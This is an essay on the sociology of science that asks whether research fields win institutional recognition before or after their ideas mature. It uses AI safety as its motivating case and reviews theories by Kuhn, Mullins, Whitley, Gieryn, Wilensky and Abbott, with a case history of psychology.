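# Does a Research Field Win Recognition Before or After Its Ideas Mature? The Case of AI Safety

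## The question and its terms

A research field is a community of researchers who work on a shared subject and recognise one another as doing so. It gains recognition when funders, universities or governments give it money, paid posts, degree programmes, journals, learned societies or sometimes a legal status. It reaches conceptual maturity when its members settle which problems matter, which methods work and what counts as proof, and produce results that later work builds on. Physics has both today, but its present state does not show which came first or whether one caused the other.

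People who run or fund a young field must decide whether to set up journals, posts and perhaps licences before its members agree on what they study, or only afterwards. Krishnan (2009), in *What Are Academic Disciplines?*, a survey of how scholars have understood the term, argues that only institutions let a discipline reproduce itself from one generation to the next, so a field without posts may lose its people before they have agreed on anything. But a journal founded too early, around a poor definition of the field, could preserve that definition for a long time. The boundaries of a field affect what its researchers read, whom they work with and whom the public treats as an expert, and the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, expect these effects to grow once journals, funders and departments have fixed the boundaries.

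AI safety is a young field in this position. Broadly, its researchers try to prevent or reduce harms from artificial intelligence. Their work includes theoretical study of alignment (how to make an advanced system's aims fit human interests), technical work on making models robust and interpreting their internal workings, tests for dangerous capabilities, and governance proposals. They disagree about what the field includes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count every project that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on a meeting of more than 100 participants, covers only technical research on general-purpose systems and excludes policy research.

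### Fields, disciplines and professions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "field" and "discipline" interchangeably, though they allow that some readers reserve "discipline" for communities with a high level of institutional recognition. In this narrower sense, a discipline is a field that has a secure place in universities, with departments, degrees and posts of its own. The narrower sense is worth keeping because it marks a stage that many fields never reach.

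Björn Hammarfelt's encyclopedia article *Discipline* (2019) collects competing definitions of a discipline, two of which differ on how secure a field must be to count as one. Jerry Jacobs requires degree-granting departments "in a large number of colleges and universities", a test that physics passes and astronomy may not. Stephen Turner requires that people with a degree in the specialism fill posts that let them award the same degree, and that the universities awarding it exchange students with one another. Jacobs's test is easier to apply because it only involves counting departments. Turner's is probably more informative for a young field, because it shows when the field can replace its own members without recruiting from other fields.

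Krishnan lists six characteristics of a discipline: an object of research, a body of specialist knowledge, theories that organise the knowledge, a technical language, methods of its own, and some institutional form such as a taught subject or a department. The first five concern ideas. Krishnan concedes that some disciplines lack several of the six. English literature, for example, has no unifying theory or method and no stable object, but universities still treat it as a discipline.

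Checklists like this make it hard to tell what came first. If a subject must have accumulated knowledge and methods before it can count as a discipline, then every discipline will have had ideas as well as departments by definition, whatever the evidence shows. Hammarfelt concludes that disciplines are primarily social and organisational constructs, which leaves the state of their ideas to be studied separately. Sugimoto and Weingart (2015), in *The kaleidoscope of disciplinarity*, compared explicit definitions of disciplines, narrative histories and attempts at measurement, and found that the criteria differed between these kinds of literature. Two scholars can therefore agree on the facts about a discipline and still date its beginning differently.

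A profession is an occupation that controls entry to its work through training, certification or law. *Professional Licensure Organizational Behavior and the Public Interest* lists three forms of that control: state licensing of practitioners, certification by a professional association, and accreditation of training programmes. A research field can win full recognition in universities without becoming a profession, as astronomy has, since no state licenses astronomers. Licensing doesn't require a research field either, and American states license barbers without one.

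A subject that wins both kinds of recognition can win them far apart in time. Medicine was among the recognised professions from which the modern academic disciplines had to separate themselves in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Yet American states began to experiment with meaningful medical licensing only in the 1870s, according to a book by the historian James Mohr, excerpted in the University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*. In London, the Royal College of Physicians had held licensing powers since 1518. The date of licensing depends mostly on politics. Medical knowledge cannot explain the gap of three and a half centuries between the two countries, since doctors in both read much the same books.

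Professions may also need knowledge of a particular kind. The sociologist Harold Wilensky studied the histories of eighteen occupations in *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964). In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980), he wrote that the paper's most original point was that an exclusive claim to a kind of work rests best on knowledge that is neither so vague that laymen already have it nor so specific that someone could easily reduce it to a routine. If he is right, agreement among experts helps a would-be profession only up to a point. Licensing also requires a body of knowledge, meaning agreed content that members must master and an examiner can test, whereas a research field can do without one for decades.

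### What to look for

Recognition leaves dated traces. Maturity mostly does not, and has to be read out of what researchers write.

| | What to date or check | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognition** | | |
| Grant | First award from a budget that names the field | Researchers relabel old work to qualify |
| Post | First chair or salaried job in the field's name | One patron may be paying for one person |
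| Degree | First graduates | Catalogues list degrees that nobody takes |
| Journal | First issue | Other journals may already carry the best work |
| Society | Founding meeting | The members may share an employer or a cause more than a subject |
| Law | Date a statute takes effect | Dates differ between countries and states |
| **Maturity** | | |
| Problems | Rival groups name the same open problems | A funder's call for proposals can produce the overlap |
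| Methods | Researchers in one group accept another group's standard of proof | The groups may share a teacher |
| Results | Later papers build on a finding without arguing for it again | Habit can look like acceptance |
| Textbooks | Independent textbooks cover the same core | Publishers want textbooks only where courses exist |

The row on degrees is based on a precaution that Brint, Proctor and colleagues (2012) took in *Declining Academic Fields in U.S. Four-Year Colleges and Universities, 1970–2006*, a study of which subjects American colleges had dropped. According to a press report on their work, *Traditional Language Programs Have Declined Steadily Over Decades*, they ignored "ghost" degrees that were still listed in a catalogue, and treated a programme as absent if nobody graduated from it in two consecutive years at the start or end of the period.

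The row on textbooks has a worse problem that is easy to miss. Textbooks need students, so a field with settled ideas but no courses will have no textbooks. Anyone who used textbooks to date the field's maturity would place it too late, which would favour the view that institutions come first. For a field without courses, review articles by rival groups are a fairer test of maturity.

Conceptual maturity also differs from conceptual separation, the degree to which a field's problems and methods differ from those of its neighbours. If a dozen researchers studied something nobody else studies, with instruments nobody else uses, and rejected one another's findings, their field would be very separate but not at all mature. A group that applied standard statistics to crop yields, with complete agreement on problems and methods, would have mature ideas but little separation, since an outside statistician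 could easily join the work. A separate field has a reason to want its own journal even if it has no results worth publishing, because outside referees cannot judge its papers.

### Order in time and cause

Recognition and maturity can stand in four relations.

- *Concept-first*: members reach agreement, and their results persuade funders and universities to grant recognition.
- *Institution-first*: recognition arrives while the ideas are still unsettled, and the posts and journals bring people together until they agree.
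- *Joint*: a little agreement wins a little recognition, which pays for more agreement, and so on upwards.
- *Decoupled*: neither brings the other about.

The decoupled pattern has serious support. Hammarfelt reports the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's view that a science develops as either its content or its institution stays stable while the other changes. A discipline in theoretical crisis can survive through its departments until it finds a new theory, and ideas can move to another department if theirs closes. Hammarfelt adds that many disciplines in the humanities and social sciences may still be pre-paradigmatic, the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for research whose practitioners do not yet share exemplary results and rules of work. These disciplines have had departments for generations. A field can therefore win recognition without being mature in Kuhn's sense, and recognition does not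 guarantee that it will mature later.

All four patterns are claims about cause, and a claim about dates is easily mistaken for one. Hammarfelt quotes a case from Kurt Danziger's history of psychology, in which psychologists brought personality, motivation and several applied areas into their discipline before they had made important contributions to them. Danziger judged it "much easier to annex such fields institutionally than to assimilate them intellectually". Institutional annexation came first, but intellectual assimilation mostly failed to follow, and on Danziger's account psychology became fragmented. The order of events in these areas therefore fits the institution-first pattern without supporting its causal claim.

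Even when a field's ideas do mature, we can conclude little from the dates. For example, if a hypothetical field's first journal appears in year 5 and its members agree on a definition of their subject in year 10, at least five explanations fit those dates.

- The editors had to decide which papers to turn away, and five years of such decisions taught authors where the edges of the subject lay. The journal produced the definition.
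- The founders had shared a working definition since year 3 and started the journal because they had enough papers that met it. Year 10 is merely when somebody wrote the definition down.
- Half-agreement in year 4 made a journal seem worthwhile, and the arguments in its pages completed the agreement.
- An industrial disaster in year 2 brought in money and able people. The money paid for the journal, the people worked out the definition, and neither depended on the other.
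- The first editors favoured their own methods and kept rivals out. Without the journal, the field would have agreed in year 7.

The last story fits none of the four patterns, because in it recognition delays maturity. It should worry funders most.

Outside causes of the kind in the disaster story are not far-fetched. Brint, Proctor and colleagues (2012), in *The Market Model and the Growth and Decline of Academic Fields*, studied American four-year colleges between 1980 and 2000 and found a strong association between changes in student demand and the institutional growth of fields. Donors' preferences also went with growth. A rush of students could pay for new chairs and at the same time supply the clever recruits who sort out the ideas. The chairs and the ideas would then rise together even if neither did anything for the other. (The finding is itself an association, so the same caution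 applies to it.)

Some evidence can distinguish between the stories. If early papers used a working definition years before anyone announced one, that would support the story in which the ideas produced the journal. Editors' letters might instead show that the editors drew the field's boundary themselves. A similar field that never had a journal gives some idea of what would have happened without one. The most useful cases are those in which a field won recognition for reasons unrelated to the state of its ideas. Hammarfelt cites the historian William Clark, who found that disciplines emerged at the University of Göttingen in the mid-eighteenth century to "facilitate ministerial paperwork". If subjects singled out for clerical convenience went on to mature faster than comparable subjects elsewhere, the institutions would have a good claim to the credit, because the quality of the subjects'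 ideas did not earn them their recognition.

### The fields nobody writes up

There are many histories of successful disciplines, but few of fields that won a chair and a journal and then disappeared, because those fields have no students who want to hear about their founders. This survivor problem can be severe. Suppose that funders give early chairs to 20 young fields, of which 5 mature and 15 close, and that historians write about all 5 survivors but only 1 of the failures. Anyone who reads those six histories will conclude that fields with early chairs mature five times in six, when the true figure is one in four. Even the true figure would not show that the chairs helped, because it includes no fields without early chairs for comparison.

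The bias affects ideas as well as institutions. Biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's 1866 rules of heredity until others rediscovered them three decades later. Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full* notes that people often use such stories to show that truth eventually prevails, but objects that the stories "reflect a selection bias". Good ideas that nobody recognised or rediscovered are missing from the record too. Histories therefore undercount both recognised fields whose ideas came to nothing and sound ideas that no institution took up. Both omissions make recognition and maturity look more closely linked than they are.

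*Declining Academic Fields in U.S. 4-Year Colleges and Universities, 1970-2006*, by Brint and colleagues, identified 22 fields that had lost ground over 35 years, only a few of them steeply. One subject that nearly vanished was administrative assistant and secretarial science, which 16.7 per cent of colleges offered in 1971 and 1.2 per cent in 2006, according to The Daily Princetonian's (2011) report on the study. On these figures, steep decline is unusual among subjects that already have degrees in many colleges. The figures are of very little use for judging young fields, because the study's "niche" category began at 5 per cent of colleges, or roughly 63 of the 1,263 it covered in 1970–71, and a field with three chairs and a journal would fall far below that. Larger and higher-status institutions were also less likely to drop a subject, so a field's survival may depend partly on the standing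 of its hosts.

A department can also disappear without its ideas having failed. Zoology had the second-largest fall among the niche fields, most likely because biology departments took over the teaching. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021), which traced 175 fields through 1.5 million preprints, found that fields consistently rise and then fall, so decline alone is weak evidence that a field won recognition too soon. To distinguish an absorbed field from a failed one, a historian has to find out whether anyone still uses the field's results. *Towards a Negative History of Science* (2022) argues for more work of this kind, on errors, ignorance and the so-called pseudosciences.

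## What theories of science and professions predict

To distinguish the four patterns, we need both dates and some idea of how agreement could produce academic posts and journals, or the reverse. Sociologists and historians have proposed several such mechanisms since the 1960s. Most of these scholars worked from a few cases whose outcomes they already knew, and almost any theory can fit cases like that. A theory is therefore more useful here if some possible history would prove it wrong.

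### From shared results to journals

In the best-known account, ideas come first. Kuhn (1962) argued in *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, that a science matures when its researchers acquire a paradigm, a concrete achievement they all take as a model for further work. The paradigm has to be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches, while still leaving them problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* provided one for the study of light, where no single view had been generally accepted since antiquity.

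The chapter's fullest example is electricity. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of it as there were important experimenters. Some took attraction as basic and explained repulsion as mechanical rebound, while others thought the two were equally fundamental. A third group thought electricity was a fluid, and some of them tried to bottle it, which led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the most effective argument for his theory, even though he never fully accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Even after his success, electricians disagreed for years about whether there was one electrical fluid or two, as Robert Symmer proposed in 1759. But they soon concluded that no experiment could settle the question, and both camps went on working from Franklin's results.

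Once the electricians shared a starting point, they could stop arguing about fundamentals, build special equipment and study a few effects closely. They also defined their field more rigidly and ignored anyone who clung to an older view. Kuhn wrote that specialist journals, specialist societies and the claim to a place in the curriculum have usually been "associated with a group's first reception of a ...". Researchers who take their foundations for granted can write short papers for one another instead of books that start from first principles, so they need specialist journals to publish in.

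Kuhn's phrase "associated with" leaves open which came first, although the surrounding argument suggests that the paradigm did. He excluded medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet an outside social need. He also limited the claim to the period between the early nineteenth century, when scientific specialisation took its institutional form, and the "very recent time" when the trappings of specialisation acquired a prestige of their own. After that point, researchers might start a journal simply because serious fields have one. AI safety falls outside the claim on both counts, whether or not it has a paradigm, because people founded it in this century to meet a public need. The electrical example also falls outside the period, since Franklin won over his colleagues about half a century before it begins.

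Fields that grow out of mature ones are a further exception. Biochemistry, for instance, arose when researchers divided and recombined mature specialties, so it did not have to begin with competing schools. Kuhn gave such splits a much larger role in his later essays. There, a new specialty breaks away, narrows its subject, develops concepts that neighbouring fields have trouble translating, and gradually acquires its own journals, society and university chairs. In this later account, a specialty separates conceptually before it wins recognition, and its maturity comes partly from the fields it grew out of.

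The obvious counterexample to Kuhn's 1962 claim would be a science from the period it covers whose members had journals and departments for decades before they shared any model achievement. Psychology and sociology are both candidates. American sociologists had their own journal from 1895, while Kuhn still thought it an open question which parts of social science had acquired paradigms. His defenders can reply that he was writing about the natural sciences, but if they exclude sociology because it lacks a paradigm, they make the claim true by definition. Historians have done little to settle the matter. O'Malley and Boucher (2005) note that scholars have long disputed the validity of Kuhn's account of scientific change, and that historians of science have shown little inclination to use his framework in their histories.

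Kuhn described the electricians before and after they agreed, but said less about how a few converts become an organised group. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins tried to explain this in *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), a study of the phage group, early molecular biologists who worked on viruses that infect bacteria. He later applied the resulting model to American sociology. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, explains the model and criticises it at length. Mullins tracked four kinds of tie between researchers: serious discussion of current work, co-authorship, the training of students, and work in the same laboratory. In his model, a group passes through four stages as these ties multiply.

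- *Normal stage*: two or more established scientists have come to see a problem in a similar way, but they may never have met, and nobody is training students to work on it.
- *Network*: like-minded researchers gather round a promising result and collaborate in twos and threes. The membership keeps changing. If the work goes well, they eventually agree on a programme and publish it.
- *Cluster*: three or more researchers with doctorates, along with their students, work closely together at one or a few institutions. The group has a name that outsiders also use.
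- *Specialty*: institutions train and recruit people for posts that belong to the subject. Former students take jobs elsewhere, and the old community spirit fades.

Mullins therefore predicts that a group will have an idea, then personal contact, then a programme, and only then regular posts. He thinks that most groups fail, and that a network without a research breakthrough is unlikely to get further. A group also needs an organiser, a place to train students, and money. Harvey complains that Mullins never analysed how researchers get such resources.

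This model resembles Kuhn's account with social detail added, but the two differ on what has to come first. The model requires only that members stick together, talk to one another and agree on a programme. It doesn't cover how the programme's ideas develop or whether they are any good. Harvey concludes that a specialty could establish itself while its subject was still pre-paradigmatic. Agreement on a plan of work is much weaker than agreement on results, and a group of researchers who were all wrong could pass through every stage.

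A specialty whose posts came before any network or programme would count against Mullins's model. This would happen if, for example, a donor endowed six chairs in a new subject and filled them with people who had never worked together, and they went on to train successors. Bioethics, which attracted foundation money early, is a good place to look for such a case. But the model's criteria are so loose that a historian could find a network behind almost any specialty. According to Harvey, Mullins treated two theories as similar if their authors cited similar sources, were colleagues or teacher and student, thought their own work similar, or had work that others thought similar. Harvey also found serious errors in Mullins's history of sociology at the University of Chicago. Mullins listed the death of the philosopher George Herbert Mead as a cause of the group's break-up, but left out the Depression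 and the retirement in 1934 of Robert Park, one of its leading figures.

### Who controls jobs, money and recruits

Richard Whitley began with the resources that Mullins left unexplained. In *Changes in the social and intellectual organisation of the sciences*, Whitley (1977) proposed that sociologists study which social arrangements suit which theoretical ideals, and what kinds of knowledge they lead to. He developed this proposal into a general theory in his 1984 book *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences*. In this theory, scientists work for reputation because the good opinion of colleagues gets them jobs, equipment and space in journals. How far they agree depends on who controls these resources.

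Whitley compared fields on two main dimensions. *Mutual dependence* is high when researchers have to build on one another's results and persuade the same colleagues that their problems matter. *Task uncertainty* increases when researchers cannot rely on their methods to give clear results (technical uncertainty) or disagree about which problems deserve attention (strategic uncertainty).

Suppose twelve foundations with different priorities support a field. A school of thought needs to convince only one of them, so twelve schools with different priorities can survive. If a government then replaces the foundations with a single committee, every applicant has to convince the same few people. Researchers move towards the problems the committee respects and describe their work in its terms. Schools that refuse to adapt lose their grants, and soon afterwards their students. As the field converges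 on the committee's priorities, strategic uncertainty falls without any new discoveries.

This is the clearest mechanism for the institution-first pattern, but it produces only part of conceptual maturity. A committee can make researchers work on the same problem without making their experiments replicable. Whitley, for example, found that economics in Britain and America had a tightly controlled theoretical core, whose members agreed on what good work looked like, surrounded by applied research with much less certain results. Funders who see researchers converge on priorities should therefore also check whether their methods have improved.

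It would count against Whitley if researchers in a field with one dominant funder stayed divided into schools for decades, or if researchers with many separate funders quickly reached agreement. A correlation between agreement and central funding is weaker evidence for him than it seems, because governments may find it easier to centralise money in fields whose members already agree on who should sit on the funding committee.

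Whitley did not think that institutions simply dictate ideas. *Social organization of knowledge*, an encyclopedia-style entry, reports that he distinguished the intellectual organisation of the sciences from their social organisation, and adds that the two do not coincide. The relation between them probably also varies by discipline. In *Scientific Communication and Cognitive Codification*, Leydesdorff (2009) gives ideas a larger role, arguing that cognitive structures vary independently of social ones and help shape how scholars organise themselves into specialties and disciplines. If so, ideas and institutions influence each other, as in the joint pattern.

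Joint accounts can be too vague to test. Suárez (2015) studied molecular evolution, a field that began in the 1960s and became a discipline by combining experimental, theoretical and comparative traditions. She draws on Stephen Toulmin and Timothy Lenoir, who held that the social and intellectual sides of science are closely interwoven in disciplines, but objects that they gave no detailed account of how a discipline forms. The objection is a good one, because the two sides could be called interwoven whatever the dates of recognition and intellectual maturity. A joint account becomes testable only when its author names the agreement among researchers that won a particular grant and the later agreement that the grant paid for.

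In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), Scott Frickel and Neil Gross compared new fields with protest movements. They defined scientific/intellectual movements as groups that pursue a research programme together against resistance from their colleagues. Posts, money and attention are limited, so a group that wants more of them for its programme threatens the people who have them now. Frickel and Gross offered four propositions, the first about how movements begin and the others about how they succeed.

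1. *High-status complaint.* A movement is more likely to emerge when prominent intellectuals are unhappy with the main tendencies in their field.
2. *Resources.* It is more likely to succeed when its members can get research money, jobs, equipment and prestige.
3. *Recruitment sites.* Its chances improve as members gain access to places where they can meet potential recruits repeatedly, such as laboratories, conferences, retreats and departments.
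4. *Framing.* Its success depends on how well members present their ideas in terms that matter to people already working in the field.

*Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a commentary on the theory, explains some of the steps. Dissatisfaction makes people ready to join a movement, and newcomers can feel it as well as eminent scholars. In the 1960s, for example, women and African American scholars entered urban studies and found that the accepted wisdom did not fit their experience. The commentary's main criticism is that Frickel and Gross mostly list conditions that make success more likely and say little about how particular institutions and networks brought about particular changes. Their fourth proposition also has a circularity problem, because a historian who knows that a movement won can always decide that its message appealed to people. Testing the proposition would require judging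 the message before the outcome was known.

Frickel explained what the theory implies about ideas in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation (*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser 2014). He said that new ideas are "necessary but insufficient explanations" for intellectual change. On his account, ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances strong enough to overturn an orthodoxy or defeat challengers. He said the belief that the best new ideas drive science is common but largely mistaken.

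The word "necessary" partly supports the concept-first view, because a movement needs a more or less coherent programme before it can organise. But having a programme does not make a field's ideas mature. Frickel and Gross set out to explain how a group gains followers, prestige and some institutional stability, which are mostly forms of recognition, and not whether its members later settle their problems and methods. Frickel's main example in the interview was the American climate debate. He argued that good data and a good theory had not been enough, because people who denied climate change organised first and blocked policy. That example concerns the political influence of scientists who already had posts and journals, so it is weak evidence about how a new field gets them.

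The theory would be in doubt if well-funded, well-connected movements won posts no more often than poor, isolated ones with comparable programmes. A fair test needs failed movements as well as successful ones, and Frickel and Gross included negative cases. But Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies by design do not produce generalisable knowledge. They give rich detail about one movement but relatively little about the wider political and institutional forces behind movements in general. He wanted explicit comparisons between disciplines, countries and types of university.

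Frickel also wanted to know whether new fields arrive in waves. Social psychology and criminology emerged in the 1930s, and universities created degrees in women's studies, African American studies and Chicano studies in the 1970s. He called these examples "far from comprehensive" and had not yet found a way to identify movements systematically across disciplines and decades. If the waves are real, a shared outside cause, such as a political movement, probably helped the fields in each wave win recognition.

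### Arguments over the boundary

Researchers also have to persuade outsiders that their subject is separate from its neighbours. In a 1983 article, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term *boundary-work* for researchers' efforts to define what counts as their field and what does not. He studied what scientists said about the boundary between science and non-science and what they stood to gain by saying it, whereas philosophers had long looked for a single criterion that separates the two.

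His best example is John Tyndall, a physicist who promoted science to the Victorian public. When Tyndall's rivals were churchmen, he presented science as practical and grounded in observation. That argument would not work against engineers, whose practical achievements were at least as impressive, so against them he presented science as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Both descriptions were partly true, and he chose between them according to whose authority and money he was competing for.

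Gieryn found three uses for such arguments. Researchers can extend their authority into areas that others control, as Tyndall did. They can also exclude rivals who claim authority in the same area. In nineteenth-century Edinburgh, critics of phrenology, which claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, called it a pseudoscience, and its leading advocate, George Combe, failed to win the university's chair of logic. Finally, researchers can protect their independence. When American officials wanted to restrict scientific communication for fear of helping the Soviet Union, a National Academy of Sciences panel responded in 1982 by distinguishing basic science from technology, which made openness in basic science look less dangerous.

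If Gieryn is right, a field's boundary will move when its members' interests change, even if their methods stay the same. It would count against him if researchers drew the boundary in the same place for every audience and it followed lasting differences in method. His theory doesn't predict whether recognition or maturity comes first, but it implies that founders who want a department have an incentive to exaggerate how different their subject is. Methods, training and citations are therefore more reliable than mission statements for dating a field's conceptual separation.

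### How occupations become professions

The question of order is more concrete for professions, because schools, associations and licensing laws all have dates. Wilensky used these dates, mainly from the United States, to find a typical sequence among his eighteen occupations. People first begin to do the work full time. Concerned about standards, they open a training school, which later affiliates with a university if it has not already done so. The teachers and other activists then set up a professional association. The association campaigns for a licensing law to protect its members' exclusive right to the work, and a formal code of ethics comes last.

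All five steps in this sequence are institutional. A would-be profession needs agreed knowledge to make its claim convincing, but developing that knowledge is not one of the steps. An occupation could therefore complete them in order whether its knowledge matured before the school opened or long after licensing began. The dates of textbooks and examination syllabuses would be more useful than the date of the ethics code for judging whether ideas or institutions came first.

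Wilensky acknowledged deviations and attributed them to the power struggles found in all occupations. This is plausible, but it makes the sequence hard to refute, since almost every occupation has had such a struggle. A fair test would be whether the order holds much more often than chance among occupations he did not study. The sociologist Theodore Caplow had already given a different order in 1954. He put the association first, followed by a new name for the occupation, then a code of ethics, which Wilensky put last, and then a campaign for legal protection, with training schools developing alongside these steps.

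Wilensky argued mainly that very few occupations would ever achieve the authority of medicine or law. He was "astonished" by how many association leaders read the article and asked him to help them achieve professional status, and he declined. They had apparently treated his history of established professions as a set of instructions. But plenty of occupations have adopted a code of ethics without any visible gain in authority.

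In *The System of Professions*, Andrew Abbott (1988) rejected the idea of a fixed sequence. Most earlier scholars had studied one profession at a time, but Abbott studied professions together, in England, France and America, because he thought each profession's history depends on its rivals. Professions compete for *jurisdiction*, or accepted control over a kind of task. Their members claim a task by diagnosing the problem, reasoning about it and treating it, and they justify all three with abstract academic knowledge. Abstract knowledge also helps them take over new work, because they can use it to redescribe another profession's problem as their own.

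Personal unhappiness was one of Abbott's main cases. In nineteenth-century America people took such troubles to the clergy, who had no systematic theory of them. Neurologists redescribed the troubles as disorders of the nerves, and psychiatrists later replaced the neurologists with theories of their own. The task changed hands because one group had a better claim to it than another, and the groups used schools, associations and laws to compete for it. The order of these steps depends on who else wants the work, since a group under attack may need a licence early and one that takes over abandoned work may not need one for years.

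It would count against Abbott if occupations followed the same steps whether or not they had competitors, or if a profession won and kept control of contested work without affecting its neighbours. Some evidence from outside America supports him. Evetts, in *Similarities in Contexts and Theorizing*, describes how governments in continental Europe regulated the training and examination of civil servants, which became the model for other university-educated occupations. She calls this "professionalization from above". Britain and America had more decentralised government and higher education, which favoured a guild-like and market-related route. Where officials set the examinations from the start, there is little reason to expect a professional association to form before regulation. Wilensky's sequence may still be a fair summary of America.

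Abbott did agree with Wilensky that a profession's knowledge must be hard to reduce to a routine. The sociologist Magali Larson added that it should be scarce. *Professions and organizations* (Muzio and Kirkpatrick, 2011) explains her idea of a "professional project", in which a group tries to convert scarce cultural and technical resources into secure income and standing, usually by controlling who may enter the profession. Agreement among experts can make their knowledge less scarce, because if they agreed completely enough to write a manual, outsiders could learn the work from it.

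### The predictions compared

| Theory | Predicted pattern | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Concept-first, for natural sciences between the early nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries | Specialist journals and societies regularly come decades before any shared model achievement |
| Mullins | A shared programme comes before regular posts, but settled results need not | A lasting specialty begins with posts for people who had no earlier network |
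| Whitley | Institution-first for agreement on priorities, with weaker effects on the reliability of methods | Schools of thought persist for decades under a single dominant funder |
| Frickel and Gross | A programme, then organisation and resources, then recognition, with later maturity left open | Movements with few resources and recruitment sites succeed as often as well-supplied ones |
| Gieryn | Boundaries follow researchers' interests, which fits several patterns | Researchers draw the same boundary for every audience, and it follows lasting differences in method |
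| Wilensky | Full-time work, school, association, licence, ethics code, with no date for maturity | The steps come in no typical order among occupations outside his sample |
| Abbott | No fixed order, because each step depends on competitors | Occupations take the same steps in the same order whether or not they have rivals |

Kuhn and Whitley disagree about why researchers come to agree. In Kuhn's account, Franklin's theory gained ground because it explained the Leyden jar, whereas in Whitley's a school can win because its supporters control the grants. Cases in which only one of these factors changes would help decide between them. Convergence after a striking result, while funding stays scattered, would favour Kuhn, and convergence after someone centralises the money, with no new result, would favour Whitley. Kuhn and Gieryn also disagree about boundaries, since Kuhn expected a field to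 become more sharply defined after it acquired a paradigm and Gieryn expected this to result from competition. Wilensky and Abbott disagree about the order in which professions develop, which Wilensky considered typical of all professions and Abbott thought depended on each profession's rivals.

The other differences are mostly about which stage of a field's development each theory describes. Mullins described how a scattered group grows into a specialty, and Frickel and Gross help explain why some groups get the money and recruits that he took as given. Whitley's theory applies best once a field has enough jobs and prestige for somebody to control, so it makes little sense to ask whether Mullins or Whitley is right about a field with nine researchers and no dedicated funder. Frickel and Gross can also accept much of what Kuhn said about results, provided that researchers with good results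 still had to organise before universities gave them posts.

Wilensky's and Kuhn's theories barely overlap. Wilensky's sequence begins when people earn a living from a kind of work, whether or not anyone researches it, and Kuhn expressly excluded medicine and law from his account. A licensing law passed before medical knowledge had settled would therefore not be evidence against Kuhn, nor would a physics journal founded after a great discovery be evidence for or against Wilensky.

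## Histories of psychology, molecular biology, materials science and cryptography

Historians and sociologists have studied psychology, molecular biology and materials science closely enough to date each field's institutions and ideas. Cryptography is a useful contrast because its founding results came before its conference, association and journal.

| Field | Recognition | Ideas | Best-fitting pattern |
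|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 1875: Wilhelm Wundt takes a philosophy chair in Leipzig. 1879: his laboratory. 1889: first French chair. 1941: German state diploma | 1860: measurement of sensation. 1885: experiments on memory. Rival schools persist long afterwards | Institution-first as far as shared methods, with no settled theory |
| Molecular biology | 1933: Rockefeller programme. 1938: the name. 1959: journal. 1964: European organisation | 1953: structure of DNA. 1961–66: genetic code | Joint, though historians dispute the effect of the money |
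| Materials science | 1960: first government-funded laboratories. 1961: Stanford renames its department. 1973: society | Before 1960: theory of crystals, taken from physics and metallurgy. 1975–80: shared framework | Institution-first for the framework |
| Cryptography | 1981: regular conference. 1982: association. 1988: journal | 1976–78: public-key papers. 1982–84: formal definitions of security | Concept-first, then joint |

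### Psychology

By the 1870s, researchers in several countries were trying to study the mind with the methods of natural science. In 1860 the German physicist Gustav Fechner had published measurements of how sensation grows with the strength of a stimulus, and Francis Galton in England and Théodule Ribot in France soon took up psychology. But only the researchers in Germany trained a continuous line of successors. To explain this, the sociologists Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins argued in *Social factors in the origins of a new science* (1966) that the ideas for a new discipline usually exist for a long time in several places, and grow only where people see a chance to make a new occupation out of them.

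Their explanation starts with a shortage of jobs in physiology. German universities created fifteen chairs of physiology between 1850 and 1864 and gave them to men of about the same age, who kept them for decades. Between 1873 and 1910 the number of physiology chairs rose only from 19 to 21, while philosophy, which already had 40, gained eight more. In the 1870s, 24 per cent of those who had qualified to teach in medical faculties stayed at the lowest academic rank, compared with 14 per cent in philosophical faculties. An ambitious physiologist therefore had good reason to move into philosophy.

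Ben-David and Collins thought that prestige kept physiologists from becoming ordinary philosophers when a shortage of jobs pushed them into philosophy. German philosophers had claimed to stand above the sciences until about 1830, but by the 1860s the success of chemistry and physiology had badly damaged their reputation. A physiologist who took a philosophy post lost status, and could recover some of it by applying laboratory methods to philosophical questions about the mind. Ben-David and Collins called this *role-hybridisation*, in which a person moves between occupations and combines the two into a new one. Fechner had combined the ideas of two fields, but he never created an occupation that students could enter.

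Wundt's career fits the explanation well. He began as a physiologist in 1857, spent 17 years as a lecturer and failed to get the Heidelberg chair of physiology in 1871. He took a philosophy chair in Zurich in 1874 and moved the next year to a better one in Leipzig, where he opened his laboratory in 1879. Nearly all the first American experimental psychologists were his students.

France is the most informative comparison because it had plenty of ideas. French researchers produced 50 books, reviews and theoretical works on experimental and physiological psychology between 1887 and 1896, against 84 in Germany and 13 in Britain. Ribot received a chair of experimental psychology in Paris in 1889, and Henri Beaunis opened a laboratory that year. But French psychology publications fell from about 700 a year in the late 1890s to fewer than 400 a year in 1911–15, while German ones rose from about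 760 to about 1,360. According to Ben-David and Collins, the French pioneers were content to remain philosophers, psychiatrists or general intellectuals, and had little interest in training a new kind of specialist. Victor Henri did train as a specialist, taking his doctorate in Göttingen, but he moved to a physiology laboratory in 1898 because no French university had a post for someone with a doctorate in experimental psychology.

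In Britain, Galton and others also took up psychology within the established role of the broad intellectual. Ben-David and Collins identified nine British experimental psychologists, most of whom drew on Wundt or his German colleague G. E. Müller. *The emergence of psychology*, a chapter on Britain, concludes that the usual criteria of professorships, journals and societies do not fit the British case, so institutional dates may understate what researchers there were doing.

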